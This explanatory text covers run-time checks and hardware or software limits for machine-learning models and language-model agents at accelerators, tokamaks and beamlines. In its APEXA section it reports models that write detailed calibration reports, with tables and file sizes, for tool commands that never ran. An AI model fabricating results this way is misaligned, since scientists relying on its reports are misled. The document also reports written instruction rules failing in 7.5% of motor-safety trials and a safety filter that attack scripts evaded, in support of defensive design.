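The full gravitational-wave search can contradict an early warning, but a telescope may already have turned in response to the warning by then. Other systems need to catch a wrong output before anyone acts on it. A *run-time check* tests one output against the data that produced it, before the deadline for acting on that output.

Testing a model in advance can show that it is wrong 2% of the time, but not which outputs will be wrong during an experiment. A run-time check is meant to detect whether the current output is wrong. Some tests, such as the hallucination measure of Li and colleagues, can't be used at run time because they require the true image.

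A check can also accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a check rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It rejects 16 wrong outputs and 49 correct ones. Only 4 of the 935 accepted outputs are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But about three-quarters of the rejections are needless, and the fallback has to handle all 65. Engineers still need to test the check in advance to find out how good it is.

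### Ensembles

Engineers can check a model's output by comparing it with the outputs of other models trained for the same task. The group is called an ensemble. They train each model from different random starting values or on a different sample of the data. During the experiment, every model processes the same input. The average of their outputs is the answer, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty.

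Five networks might estimate one plasma's temperature as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 units, and another's as 60, 85, 95, 120 and 140. The average is 100 both times, but the standard deviation is 1.6 for the first plasma and 31 for the second. The estimates vary more where training data are sparse, because each network's output then depends more on its random starting weights.

In *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas*, Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on simulations of DIII-D to predict the temperature and density at the edge of the plasma. They flagged the points where the networks disagreed most, which were about 13% of points at the inner of the two surfaces that receive the plasma's exhaust and about 3% at the outer one. The flags were mostly in the right place, because the temperature predictions were also least accurate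 at the inner surface, where the plasma can be in either of two very different states.

Five networks need about five times the computing of one, though they can run in parallel. AXOL1TL, the CMS anomaly-detection network, uses 4.3% of its chip's basic logic, so five copies would use roughly a fifth of the chip's basic logic and add little delay.

An ensemble misses errors that its members share. If they were all trained on data from a miscalibrated sensor, they will agree on the wrong answer, just as several gravitational-wave searches can all flag the same glitch as a signal. Members can also end up nearly identical by chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes *repulsive ensembles*, which add a penalty during training when members become too similar. In a small classification test, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy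 was 0.066 for one network, 0.052 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.041 for a repulsive one. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the evidence that repulsion helps is weak.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* estimates an unknown curve from a few measured points, on the assumption that nearby points have similar values. It is the statistical model behind most Bayesian optimisation. Its uncertainty is small next to a measurement and grows with distance. With a common choice of settings and a single noise-free measurement, the uncertainty at distance d, as a share of what it was before the measurement, is

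√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

Here ℓ is the distance over which values are assumed to stay similar. The uncertainty is 47% at half that distance from the data, 80% at the full distance and 99% at twice it. Far from all its data, a Gaussian process therefore gives an uncertainty almost as large as it would with no data, whereas an ordinary network may give a confident answer.

The user or an automatic fit has to choose the length scale ℓ. If the real curve changes over distances shorter than ℓ, the uncertainty will be too small. Once the settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values. A misread X-ray pattern therefore reduces the uncertainty around it as much as a correct reading does, so a Gaussian process can't catch the kind of mistake that left false anatase on the Cornell map.

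Computing time is another problem because the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of measurements doubles. The calculation is practical for a few hundred beamline measurements but not for millions of plasma readings, for which researchers use approximations.

### An ensemble that follows drift at DIII-D

One such approximation was part of a test on drifting tokamak data. In *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025) predicted how far the large magnet coils at DIII-D bend sideways during a discharge. In some configurations, the coils have bent far enough to touch other parts and cause brief short circuits.

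The network takes nine signals, mostly coil currents and magnetic measurements. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, so the network needs only one run to give a prediction and its uncertainty. Training penalises the network for mapping very different inputs to similar internal values, which would stop the last layer from recognising an unfamiliar input.

The team trained the network on about 70% of a set of 1,477 discharges and tested it on later ones, numbered 150,000 to 160,000. A copy that was not updated during the test was off by 22.4% on average, while one that was trained a little more after every discharge, using the five most recent, was off by 4.2%.

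Five discharges cover roughly an hour of operation. A short memory is better for sudden changes and a long one for gradual wear, so the team also ran five copies that learned from the last 1, 5, 20, 40 and 200 discharges respectively. Averaging their predictions cut the remaining error by another 6%. Weighting each prediction by 1/σ², where σ is that copy's own uncertainty, cut it by 10% instead. For example, two copies with uncertainties of 1 and 2 get weights of 80% and 20%.

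Most of the benefit therefore came from the updates. The ensemble's 10% may not justify training and running five networks, although the comparison slightly understated its advantage. The team compared it with the best single copy, and operators would not know in advance which copy that was.

The uncertainties are more relevant to run-time checks. Their correlation with the actual errors was 0.58, which is high enough to help with weighting but too low to identify every bad prediction. As the data drifted, the fixed network's uncertainty rose, but not by enough. The share of true values that fell within its error bars differed from the expected share by an average of about 3% on familiar data and 22% on later data. With updates, the average difference was about 7%.

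These results came from replaying recorded data. They also depended on sensors that measure the true deflection in every discharge and soon reveal the network's error. A disruption predictor has no such feedback when its alarm ends the discharge. The team had also removed discharges in which a sensor stuck near zero. A live system would have to detect these faults itself, or it would train on the faulty readings.

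### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into an error bar with a guaranteed success rate. It works with any model, including a bad one. Engineers run the finished model on *calibration data*, which it has not seen and for which they know the right answers, and sort the errors by size. For n errors and a target success rate of 1 − α, they take the error at position

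(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and use it as the error bar for every new prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a beam's position, and its errors on nine calibration examples were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 micrometres. For a success rate of 80%, the interval extends either side of the prediction by the eighth-smallest error, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That error is 7 micrometres, so a prediction of 50 micrometres gives an interval of 43 to 57 micrometres.

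When the new error is ranked with the nine old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of those places it is no larger than the eighth-smallest old error, so the interval contains the true value at least 80% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the model or on the shape of the error distribution.

A higher success rate needs more calibration data. With nine examples, a 95% target would require a tenth error, but there are only nine. A useful interval needs at least 19 examples for 95%, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%. Almost all the work happens before the experiment. At run time, the software only adds and subtracts a stored number, which even a trigger chip could do.

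For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), which applies the method to collider physics, explains that the set can contain several labels when the data are ambiguous. At a beamline, a set containing two crystal phases could be a reason to measure again.

### An average guarantee can hide a bad region

The guarantee covers the average of all inputs, so it can hold even when the error bars fail badly for one kind of input. This happened in a test for FACET-II, an accelerator at SLAC that sends pairs of electron bunches through a plasma. In *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked a network that predicts both bunches from 37 machine settings in less than a second. They calibrated and tested it on 1,000 new simulations, aiming for a success rate of 90%.

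The error bars actually contained the simulated value 89.5–90.9% of the time for every beam property. But in the fifth of cases where the machine generally squeezed the leading bunch hardest, the fixed error bars for horizontal dispersion (how an electron's horizontal position depends on its energy) contained it only 62% of the time. Adaptive error bars, which use two extra models to predict where the network will do badly, raised this to 80%.

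A wide error bar can warn an operator not to rely on a prediction. For the leading bunch's peak current, the fixed error bar ran from about a fifth of the predicted value to five times that value. The adaptive error bar was narrower, typically a factor of 2.3, but still wide enough to give the same warning. The network smooths out the sharp spikes in a compressed bunch, and its typical prediction was only 43% of the simulated peak.

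Haußmann and colleagues explain that, in general, no method can guarantee the success rate for every individual input without making assumptions about the data.

### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The counting argument requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Drift breaks this requirement. If an ageing magnet adds 3 micrometres to every error in the example above, the nine errors become 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 15. The old error bar of 7 now covers only six of them, or 67%, and the operator's screen shows no sign of the change.

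The loss has a limit if the shift is small. Let ρ be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. A proof in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that the success rate is still at least

1 − α − ρ

With a 90% coverage target and a shift of ρ = 0.15, coverage can't fall below 75%, but operators rarely know ρ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such shifts are common and that engineers have to estimate the resulting loss of coverage before they can correct for it.

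Exchangeability can also fail from the start. Wu and colleagues could have calibrated with examples left over from training, but 62% of those shared their injector settings with a training example. The network's errors on them were therefore too small, and the resulting intervals covered only 80–91% of new cases. A controller that picks its own settings also breaks the assumption, because it may favour settings where the network is wrong. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not apply to such a controller. Because they calibrated on simulations, they say it does not apply to the physical machine either.

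Other uncertainty estimates have the same problem. Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a repulsive ensemble, conformal prediction and a network with random weights on a simple curve. Within the range of the training data, the error bars of all four contained about the right share of true values. When the test included points outside that range, the share was clearly wrong for all four.

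### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A system can instead test the input and refuse to answer if it is too far from the training data. A simple version stores the average and spread of each training signal and measures how far a new reading is from the average. It should also account for signals that normally move together. For two signals with correlation r, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from average in standard deviations. The combined distance is

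√[(z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)]

Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2 standard deviations high, their combined distance from the mean is about 2, which is unremarkable. If one reads 2 high and the other 2 low, the distance is about 9, although each reading would pass a range check. With a handful of signals, calculating this distance takes only a few multiplications, which is fast enough for a plasma controller. For images, software usually measures the distance between compressed versions, which works only if dissimilar images remain far apart after compression.

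The test catches new operating conditions and many sensor faults. It misses changes that leave the inputs looking normal, such as the ageing magnet whose field weakens at the same current. It also flags harmless changes. If engineers set the limit so that 1% of ordinary inputs fail, a controller that runs a thousand times a second will reject about ten inputs every second, and its fallback has to handle those cases.

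A real discovery also looks unfamiliar. CMS's anomaly triggers use much the same calculation as a test for unfamiliar input, but they use it to keep the strange events. A facility that threw away every input flagged as unfamiliar would lose the data most likely to contain something new.

When data are unfamiliar, the best response is to reject the model's interpretation and keep the data. This is easy at a beamline, where the software can save the pattern unlabelled and either measure the spot again or call a scientist. Most of these calls will be false alarms, for the same reason that most warnings of a rare disruption are false. A collider trigger doesn't have room to keep every unfamiliar event, so a limited share of its output has to go to such events.

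### Testing an output against physics

Physical laws provide a check that doesn't depend on the training data. The simplest tests check whether an output is within physical limits. For example, a density can't be negative, a detector can't be in a position that the beamline's geometry rules out, and a sample can't transmit more X-rays than reach it. These tests take almost no time, but they miss most wrong answers because most are physically possible.

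Conservation laws provide a strict check on an output, but they need careful use. In a collider, the particles' momenta perpendicular to the beam should add up to almost zero. An imbalance can mean that the software has misread a particle's energy, or that an invisible particle carried the momentum away. A trigger that rejected every collision with an imbalance would therefore discard one of the main signs of new physics.

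Physicists can also use a law to calibrate an instrument. VAMOS++, a spectrometer at the GANIL laboratory in France, identifies ions by measuring their mass-to-charge ratio. To get the mass, physicists also need the charge, which they calculate from the energy the ion leaves in ten detector segments. Each segment needs its own correction factor, which changes with gas pressure and age.

*Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (Rejmund and Lemasson, 2026) describes a program that finds the calibration factors without labelled data, using the fact that atomic masses are close to whole numbers. An ion with a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.5 and a charge of 40 has a mass of 100. If the software misreads the charge as 41, the mass comes out as 102.5, which is not close to a whole number. The program starts with a rough guess of the average charge,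 looks for charges that bring the masses closest to whole numbers, adjusts the factors to match, and repeats. It restarts the network after each round so that early mistakes don't reinforce themselves.

Training on 10 million ions took about six minutes. The typical error in the charge was 0.198, compared with 0.177 for a specialised network that needed labelled data. Starting guesses of 36, 39 and 42 led to factors that differed by less than 0.5%, so the result depends little on the starting guess.

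The whole-number rule can't reliably check a single ion. A misread charge of 42 in the example would give a mass of 105, which passes. The final masses were typically 0.23 from a whole number, compared with 0.29 for random masses. The rule works because millions of ions with different charges have to satisfy it together. The method also corrects each segment as a whole, so it misses local faults. A comparison with the specialised network revealed errors near the wires that support the detector's window.

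Rejmund and Lemasson recalculated the factors every 12 hours during a run to follow changes in the detector. This checks the instrument more than individual outputs. Operators could use a record of the factors to notice drift before it spoils an experiment.

### Predicting the raw data from the image

A more general test is to work backwards from the interpretation to the data. If a reconstructed image is right, software should be able to calculate from it what the detector recorded. In ptychography, the software multiplies the image by the known beam and applies a Fourier transform to get the expected diffraction pattern.

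Vong, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks*, use this calculation to correct a network while it is in use. Their earlier network often got the overall scale of an image wrong on unfamiliar data, and sometimes produced samples that transmitted more X-rays than they received. The new network outputs two images without units, the real and imaginary parts of the sample's effect on the X-rays. Software calculates the wave that each would produce at the detector, Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, and predicts the brightness as

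|s₁Ψ₁ + s₂Ψ₂|²

The correction then sets the two scale factors, s₁ and s₂, to the values that bring the predictions closest to the measured patterns. The network doesn't change, so the correction adds almost no time. Together with other improvements, it cut the mismatch between predicted and measured patterns by up to a factor of five on five datasets from several instruments. Fitting only two numbers to datasets of 960 to 25,921 patterns is unlikely to cause overfitting, so the better match is probably real.

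Beamline software could check each image at run time and reject any whose remaining mismatch after the fit is above a set limit. Vong and colleagues did not test such a limit, and their results suggest it would miss some errors. When they added the same scaling to a network with the older type of output, the scaling corrected the brightness, but the images of the sample's absorption were still poor. Even the new network understates differences in phase. The method also assumes that the beam is known and hasn't changed since training. If the beam has changed, the software compares the data with predictions for the wrong beam.

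### Acting first and checking afterwards

If a good check takes too long, a facility can use *two-speed checking*, acting on the fast answer while a slower, trusted method works on the same data. When the slow result arrives, the system compares the two and continues, corrects itself or stops. Le Houx proposes a similar separation for beamlines, so that simple rules can keep steering an experiment when the full reconstruction would miss the deadline.

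Sometimes there is time for both a quick and a slower analysis before the next action. In an autonomous system for neutron experiments, described in *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (2026), a quick fit takes about 100 milliseconds. A slower calculation, which runs when triggered, takes about 500 milliseconds and draws 1,000 samples of the model's parameters. The quick fit finds one good explanation of the data, while sampling can show that quite different explanations fit nearly as well.

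More often, errors can build up while the slow method runs. The electron-microscope network described earlier takes 5 seconds per image and the conventional software takes 30 minutes, so the network could produce 360 images before the first check finishes. The slow method can then check only a sample. If it checks a random 5% of images, it has a 95% chance of examining at least one of any 59 images. Sampling is a good way to find a fault that affects every image, such as a wrong focus, but it will miss most one-off errors.

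Two-speed checking suits actions that people can reverse or that do little harm before the check finishes, such as choosing the next scan, making small changes to a magnet within safe limits, or sending an alert that the sender can withdraw. It doesn't suit deleting collision data or firing pellets into a plasma to limit a disruption. The facility can sometimes delay a deletion by holding the data in a buffer, but a check on the pellet trigger has to finish before the trigger fires.

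The slow method should also be independent of the fast one. Vong and colleagues suggest starting conventional reconstruction from their network's image, which would save time but may reproduce the network's mistakes. A facility that uses conventional reconstruction as a check should therefore start at least some reconstructions from scratch.

### Must a reliable check cost as much as the full analysis?

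A sceptic could argue that run-time checks will always let some errors through, because a check fast enough to run during an experiment has to take shortcuts. Knowing that an answer is right requires working out the right answer, and if there were time for that, nobody would need the fast model.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Diaw and colleagues built a network that predicts the whole edge of a plasma from five control settings in 16 milliseconds on one processor core. Working backwards from a plasma to its settings takes 1,200 steps of trial and correction from each of five starting points. That is 6,000 runs of the network, which take at least 96 seconds, while checking a proposed set of settings takes one run. In ptychography, conventional software repeats roughly the same calculation hundreds of times to find an image, while checking an image requires doing it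 only once.

But this kind of check can pass a wrong answer that fits the data. Suppose a detector records only the combined brightness of two pixels, and the total is 8. The pixels could be 3 and 5, or 6 and 2, and both pairs would pass. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) notes that in medical-style scans, comparing an image with the data can remove errors that affect the measurements, but not errors in the part of the object that the instrument doesn't measure. Diaw and colleagues likewise warn that settings which reproduce a plasma well are not necessarily the true ones.

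Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out how large such errors can be. They consider all the realistic objects that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise, and find the difference between the two that are least alike. If a reconstruction is realistic and fits the data, it can't contain a false detail larger than the largest such difference for that instrument. They also prove that small false details are unavoidable for any method that is very stable or that always gives nearly the same image for the same data.

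These results help with the cost problem, because a facility can calculate the limit before the experiment and then trust only features larger than it. However, the limit depends on the list of realistic objects, which Iagaru and colleagues often represent with a finite set of example images. The limit might not hold for an object unlike any of them, so the guarantee is weakest when an experiment finds something new.

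Some errors cannot be detected from a single output. *Real-space overlap is not enough* (2026) studied electron ptychography with a beam so narrow in angle that the recorded patterns contain no information about relative phase. The conventional software then recovers the crystal lattice correctly but may shift it sideways or swap bright and dark. To detect these errors, the paper recommends repeating the reconstruction from different starting guesses to see whether the result changes. Each repeat takes as much work as the original analysis.

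Even then, repeating the analysis only shows that the data don't settle the question. Measuring one of the two pixels separately would show whether they are 3 and 5 or 6 and 2, which more computing can't determine. For an ambiguous image, a facility may do better to spend the available time on another measurement than on a more thorough check. A disruption warning is even harder to verify because the disruption hasn't happened yet, so there are no data to compare the warning with. Engineers can test the inputs and the model's uncertainty, but they can't confirm the warning itself before they have to act.

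## Limits enforced outside the model

A facility has to act on a disruption warning before anyone can confirm it, but it can restrict in advance what any program can do. An *external limit* is a rule in hardware or ordinary software that applies regardless of what the model outputs. If a magnet's power supply cannot deliver more than 100 amperes, a request for 500 fails, whether it came from a neural network or from an operator's typing error.

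Instructing a language-model agent never to request more than 100 amperes is weaker than enforcing that limit outside the model, because the instruction protects the magnet only as long as the agent complies. A run-time check tests whether an answer is true. An external limit does not, so the limit would allow a request for 80 amperes even if the right setting were 40.

### Interlocks and bounds

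Accelerators had external limits long before they had AI. A stray beam can heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting, damage vacuum parts, or make nearby equipment radioactive. Facilities therefore use *interlocks*, devices that block an unsafe action no matter who or what requests it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* points out that a single violation may do irreversible damage.

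Limits can restrict both the range of a setting and how fast it changes. Limiting the rate of change matters for superconducting magnets because a sudden change of current can stop them superconducting. Suppose a controller can raise a plasma's heating power to 8 megawatts, but by no more than 0.1 megawatts every 20 milliseconds. If a faulty reading makes it request 8 megawatts when the power is at 4, the power will have risen by only 1 megawatt after 200 milliseconds. By then the controller has had ten new readings, and if they are correct, it can reverse the change. If the faulty readings continue, the power still reaches 8 megawatts after 0.8 seconds.

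The firmest limit is to leave out any connection that could carry a command from the model to the equipment. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coating machine for which a language-model agent writes the recipes. A separate industrial controller runs the vacuum system, and the computer that executes the recipes can read the state of the vacuum but can't command it.

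Interlocks must also act in time. SuperKEKB's abort system can be too slow to prevent damage from a sudden beam loss even when it works as designed.

### PACMAN

In September 2026, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory publicised PACMAN, a framework for running several machine-learning models in a tokamak's control system. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe its four stages in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*.

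The first stage collects measurements and checks them for errors, such as a temperature at or below zero, a reading that is too old, or a calculation of the plasma's shape that didn't converge. In the second stage, the models predict what the plasma is doing or about to do. In the third, controllers turn these predictions into commands. The fourth applies the limits to the commands before passing them on. Models can't exchange data with other models, and controllers can't exchange data with other controllers, so the team can add or replace one without changing the rest.

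Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that a full cycle usually takes about 20 milliseconds. The models themselves mostly need much less time, as the five experiments at DIII-D show.

| Task | What the model's output controlled | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the plasma's pressure on target and create a layer that keeps heat in | Particle beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
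| Predict and avoid tearing modes, instabilities that break up the magnetic field's structure | Direction of the microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; a separate controller used the prediction | 0.2 ms |
| Detect and suppress waves driven by fast particles | Particle beams | 0.65 ms |
| Steer density and rotation towards chosen profiles | Particle beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

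In the tearing-mode experiment, ordinary rules determine how the machine responds to the model's prediction. The model gives the probability of a tearing mode within a set time, and software smooths it so one bad reading has little effect. When the smoothed probability passes 10%, the controller redirects one of DIII-D's six microwave sources to the place where the mode would form. At 20% it redirects a second, and so on. Nuclear News reports that the model predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, whereas conventional controllers react only once it has begun.

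PACMAN's last stage clamps each command between a minimum and a maximum. The clamps cover beam and microwave power, gas valve voltages, mirror angles and the currents in certain magnetic coils. The controller for fast-particle waves is also limited in how quickly it can change the beam power. Many of the same limits exist in the lower-level programs that operate the hardware, which would still enforce them if a programming error disabled PACMAN's clamps.

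Rothstein and colleagues describe all five experiments as successful, which is good evidence that the framework can run varied models on a live tokamak. But they don't report how often a clamp changed a command, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well the framework's limits work when a model fails.

### After a limit blocks a command

If an input to a PACMAN controller has an error, the controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the last stage sends neither and informs the operators. gHale (2026) writes in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* that this stage "resolves conflicts", but the version in the paper only withholds the conflicting commands.

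Sending nothing is safe when the plasma is steady, but it can be the worst choice when an instability is growing. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a future version could start a controlled shutdown of the plasma instead. That would be a proper fallback if it were quick enough. They consider PACMAN unsuitable for sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can end in a disruption in under a millisecond.

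The coating machine had a similar gap. Nobody had defined a safe state for it to hold when a fault paused a recipe, so no valve closed and the gas kept flowing. An agent could abort the recipe, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and the abort command returned long before it finished. An open dialog box could stall the shutdown until a person dismissed it.

Penkov and colleagues conclude from such cases that the agent should read the state of the machine after every command, because a successful reply means only that the software accepted the request. In one case, the control software accepted a command with the wrong format and discarded it without a record, so the power supply stayed off while the caller had good reason to think it was on. Repeating a command after the connection drops is also risky because the first one may already have taken effect, so the team's software automatically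 repeats only requests to read data.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

An interlock that stops the beam protects the accelerator but interrupts the experiment. A program that tunes the machine should therefore avoid settings that would set off the interlock. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* does this with a second statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the amount of beam lost. The program may try a setting x only if

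m(x) + β × u(x) ≤ L

Here m(x) is the predicted loss, u(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction, L is the limit, and β sets the safety margin.

Suppose a magnet's present setting gives a beam loss of 4, and the interlock stops the beam at 10. The model predicts a loss of 4 at other settings, with an uncertainty that grows towards 5 far from any measurement. Engineers have assumed that losses stay similar over about 3 amperes, and they set β to 2. At 2 amperes from the present setting, the uncertainty is 3, so the left side of the formula is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. This is the highest value allowed, so the program can go there. At 3 amperes, the uncertainty is 4 and the sum is 12, so it cannot. If the program measures a loss of 4 at 2 amperes, it can next go to about 4.5 amperes from the original setting, so it reaches distant settings only through nearer ones that proved safe.

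In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, an X-ray laser and a high-intensity proton machine. Their version, which also limits the size of each step, tuned up to 16 settings at once subject to 224 constraints. They call the results promising.

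The method's safety depends on its second model. If losses in the example change over 1 ampere instead of 3, the uncertainty at 2 amperes should be almost 5. The sum would then be nearly 14, and the program should go no further than about 0.7 amperes. With the wrong assumption, it goes three times as far, and the formula still classifies the step as safe. A cap on step size helps because it doesn't depend on the model. With steps of half an ampere, the program would probably measure a rising loss before it reached the limit.

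Even a correct model leaves some risk. With β = 2, a setting at the edge of what the formula allows has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. If ten constraints are at their edges and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 20%. Raising β to 3 cuts that combined chance to just over 1%, but the program then explores more slowly.

Safe Bayesian optimisation predicts which settings are safe, so the accelerator still needs its interlocks. If a prediction is wrong, the interlock stops the beam and the team loses some time, whereas the same mistake could damage the machine if there were no interlock.

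### Controllers that learn by trial and error

An optimiser starts a new search each time operators need to tune the machine. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a controller they can reuse. During training, the controller tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and learns to favour the actions that score well.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes several trials on working accelerators. At AWAKE, an experiment at CERN, a controller learned in about 350 tries, or half an hour of beam time, to correct the beam's path using eleven adjustable settings. At ARES in Germany, controllers that had trained only in simulation adjusted the real beam. Two experienced operators achieved a slightly smaller error but took about ten times as long.

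A trained controller can also go out of date. On AWAKE's electron line, controllers retested weeks or months after training needed more steps or never found a good setting, because the machine had drifted. The limits therefore have to hold even when the controller no longer works well, which is hard to arrange if the controller itself learned them.

Most of these projects handle safety by adding penalties to the reward or by clipping each command to an allowed range. If a setting earns 10 points for a stronger beam and the penalty for breaking a limit is only 5, training teaches the controller to break the limit. A larger penalty makes that less likely but can't rule it out in conditions that training didn't cover. In the first AWAKE trial, the software restarted the attempt whenever the controller broke an operating bound. The restarts taught the controller where the bounds were but did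 not guarantee safety during the trial.

Clipping each setting to its allowed range works regardless of what the controller has learned, as long as separate software does it. But it can miss a dangerous combination of settings. Suppose two magnets may each draw up to 80 amperes and share a power supply that can deliver 100. If a controller requests 70 and 50, clipping changes neither because both are within range, but the total of 120 exceeds what the supply can deliver. *Action projection* finds the nearest combination that meets all the limits, in this case 60 and 40. It requires a small calculation at every step, and engineers have to know about the shared supply and specify its limit.

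Another problem is that training in a simulator rewards settings that score well only because the simulator is wrong. At FERMI, a free-electron laser in Italy, researchers trained an ensemble of neural networks to imitate the machine, then trained a controller on their predictions. A predicted gain is doubtful where the networks disagree.

Suppose the best familiar setting gives an intensity of 105, and five networks predict 150, 90, 70, 110 and 80 for an unusual one. A controller trained on the first network alone would learn to choose the unusual setting. The five predictions average 100, so a controller trained on all five would learn to choose the familiar one. The FERMI team used the disagreement between networks to decide when to stop training on predictions and test the controller on the real laser. Controllers trained this way needed less beam time than those trained directly on the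 laser, but direct training gave better results once there were enough data.

An ensemble makes harmful requests less common but doesn't block any, and it still misses errors that all its networks share.

### Calibrations that never ran

A language-model agent can do harm without moving anything if it reports work it never did. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Argonne's X-ray source that calibrates detectors and converts their images into diffraction curves. A scientist writes a request in plain language, and the agent carries it out with 61 software tools.

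The team asked leading language models to compare two calibrations. Some returned a full report, with a table of the detector's geometry, the sizes of the output files and a statement that the files were identical. But the commands never ran, and the files did not exist. One cause was that the service connecting the model to the tools sometimes dropped a request without reporting an error. The model then wrote its answer as though the tool had replied.

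APEXA now has a guard, written in ordinary code, between the model and the user. If the model's response contains a tool request but no tool ran in that turn, the guard withholds the response, tells the model what went wrong and makes it try again. After repeated failures, the user gets a message that no tool ran. The guard has to recognise several request formats because different models write them differently.

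In a later case, an analysis needed a file describing a crystal's structure, but the download had failed. No tool had returned a location for the file, so APEXA reported it missing and did not start the analysis.

This rule is a strong safeguard against results invented without running any tool, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often models invented results, so its benefit is hard to measure. As they describe it, the rule might also miss an answer that combines one real analysis with one invented analysis, because it applies when no tool ran in a turn. A stricter guard could require every number in a report to match a value in some tool's output.

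APEXA also tests whether a calibration is physically possible. On real data from one beamline, it determined that the sample was about 900 millimetres from the detector, and this distance varied by 0.02 millimetres across a series of exposures. Two different reference materials gave distances within 0.03 millimetres of each other, which suggests that the result reflects the instrument and not the material. In the same series, APEXA rejected two calibrations with impossible geometry. They put the beam centre in the wrong place, in some cases at a negative position, and their remaining error was hundreds of times that of a good calibration.

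### Written instructions and coded limits

APEXA can also move a beamline's motors. Before any command reaches a motor, the software checks the target position, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration. It blocks any single move longer than half the motor's range.

The team compared these coded limits with the same rules written only in the model's instructions. They tested four language models on a simulated motor controller in 50 situations where the right response was to refuse, for a total of 200 trials. With the coded limits, no unsafe command got through. With the written rules, 15 did (7.5%), including some from each model.

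The code gives the same answer every time, which makes the zero less surprising and means that testing it with four models adds little to testing it with one. The 15 is a rough figure because the team ran that half of the test only once, in May 2026. Newer models may follow written rules more reliably, but a beamline motor may make hundreds of moves in a shift, so even a much lower failure rate would be too high for a move that can break something.

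The test also could not detect mistaken refusals, because every situation called for a refusal. Software that blocked all movement would have received the same perfect score of zero. Penkov and colleagues mention a better test design from another laboratory, where a language model writes control code for a trapped-ion experiment. That team tested its safety filter with 1,932 attack scripts and 631 legitimate ones. The filter accepted all the legitimate scripts, but the attacks showed that a program could evade one of its stages.

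An incident with the coating machine is a small example of the same difference on real hardware. An operator had left the control software in local mode, which blocks recipes from the agent. The agent had instructions to stop if this happened, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed. The block stayed in place, and no recipe ran.

### A mirror that passed every safety check

The machine makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of one pair of layers, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. Penkov and colleagues asked the agent for 30 pairs with a period of 6.85 nanometres and decided in advance to accept an error of up to 3%.

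The agent's access key allowed it to submit recipes but not to operate devices directly, and the control software checked every command against that key. The hardware interlocks applied to the agent as they do to a person at the control panel. Another program checked each recipe for errors before the machine ran it. The agent couldn't raise its own score, because people entered all the measurements and it could write only to its own part of the laboratory's records.

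The first two mirrors had periods about 20% too long. The recipe had passed its check without warnings, and its arithmetic was right. The laboratory's records gave a carbon rate of 0.0403 nanometres a second, so 133.43 seconds should have produced 5.38 nanometres. But the machine was depositing carbon about 30% faster, so the layers came out at about 7 nanometres. A limit on the thickness calculated from the recipe would not have helped, because the calculation would have used the same outdated rate.

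Two other errors passed the safety layer. The machine once ran an entire recipe with no mirror in the holder, because the operator forgot to load one and neither the agent nor the safety layer could detect that it was missing. In every mirror, the ruthenium base layer was about 13 nanometres thick instead of 19.7. The agent had used a deposition rate measured on layers of about 1.5 nanometres, and it kept the same deposition time after measurements showed the shortfall.

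The team corrected the main error by measuring the first two mirrors with X-rays and giving the agent the thicknesses. The agent revised its deposition times, and the next mirror was 2.26% off target. After a second correction, the error was 0.79%. These results show that the method can work, but four scored mirrors from one machine are too few to show how often it will.

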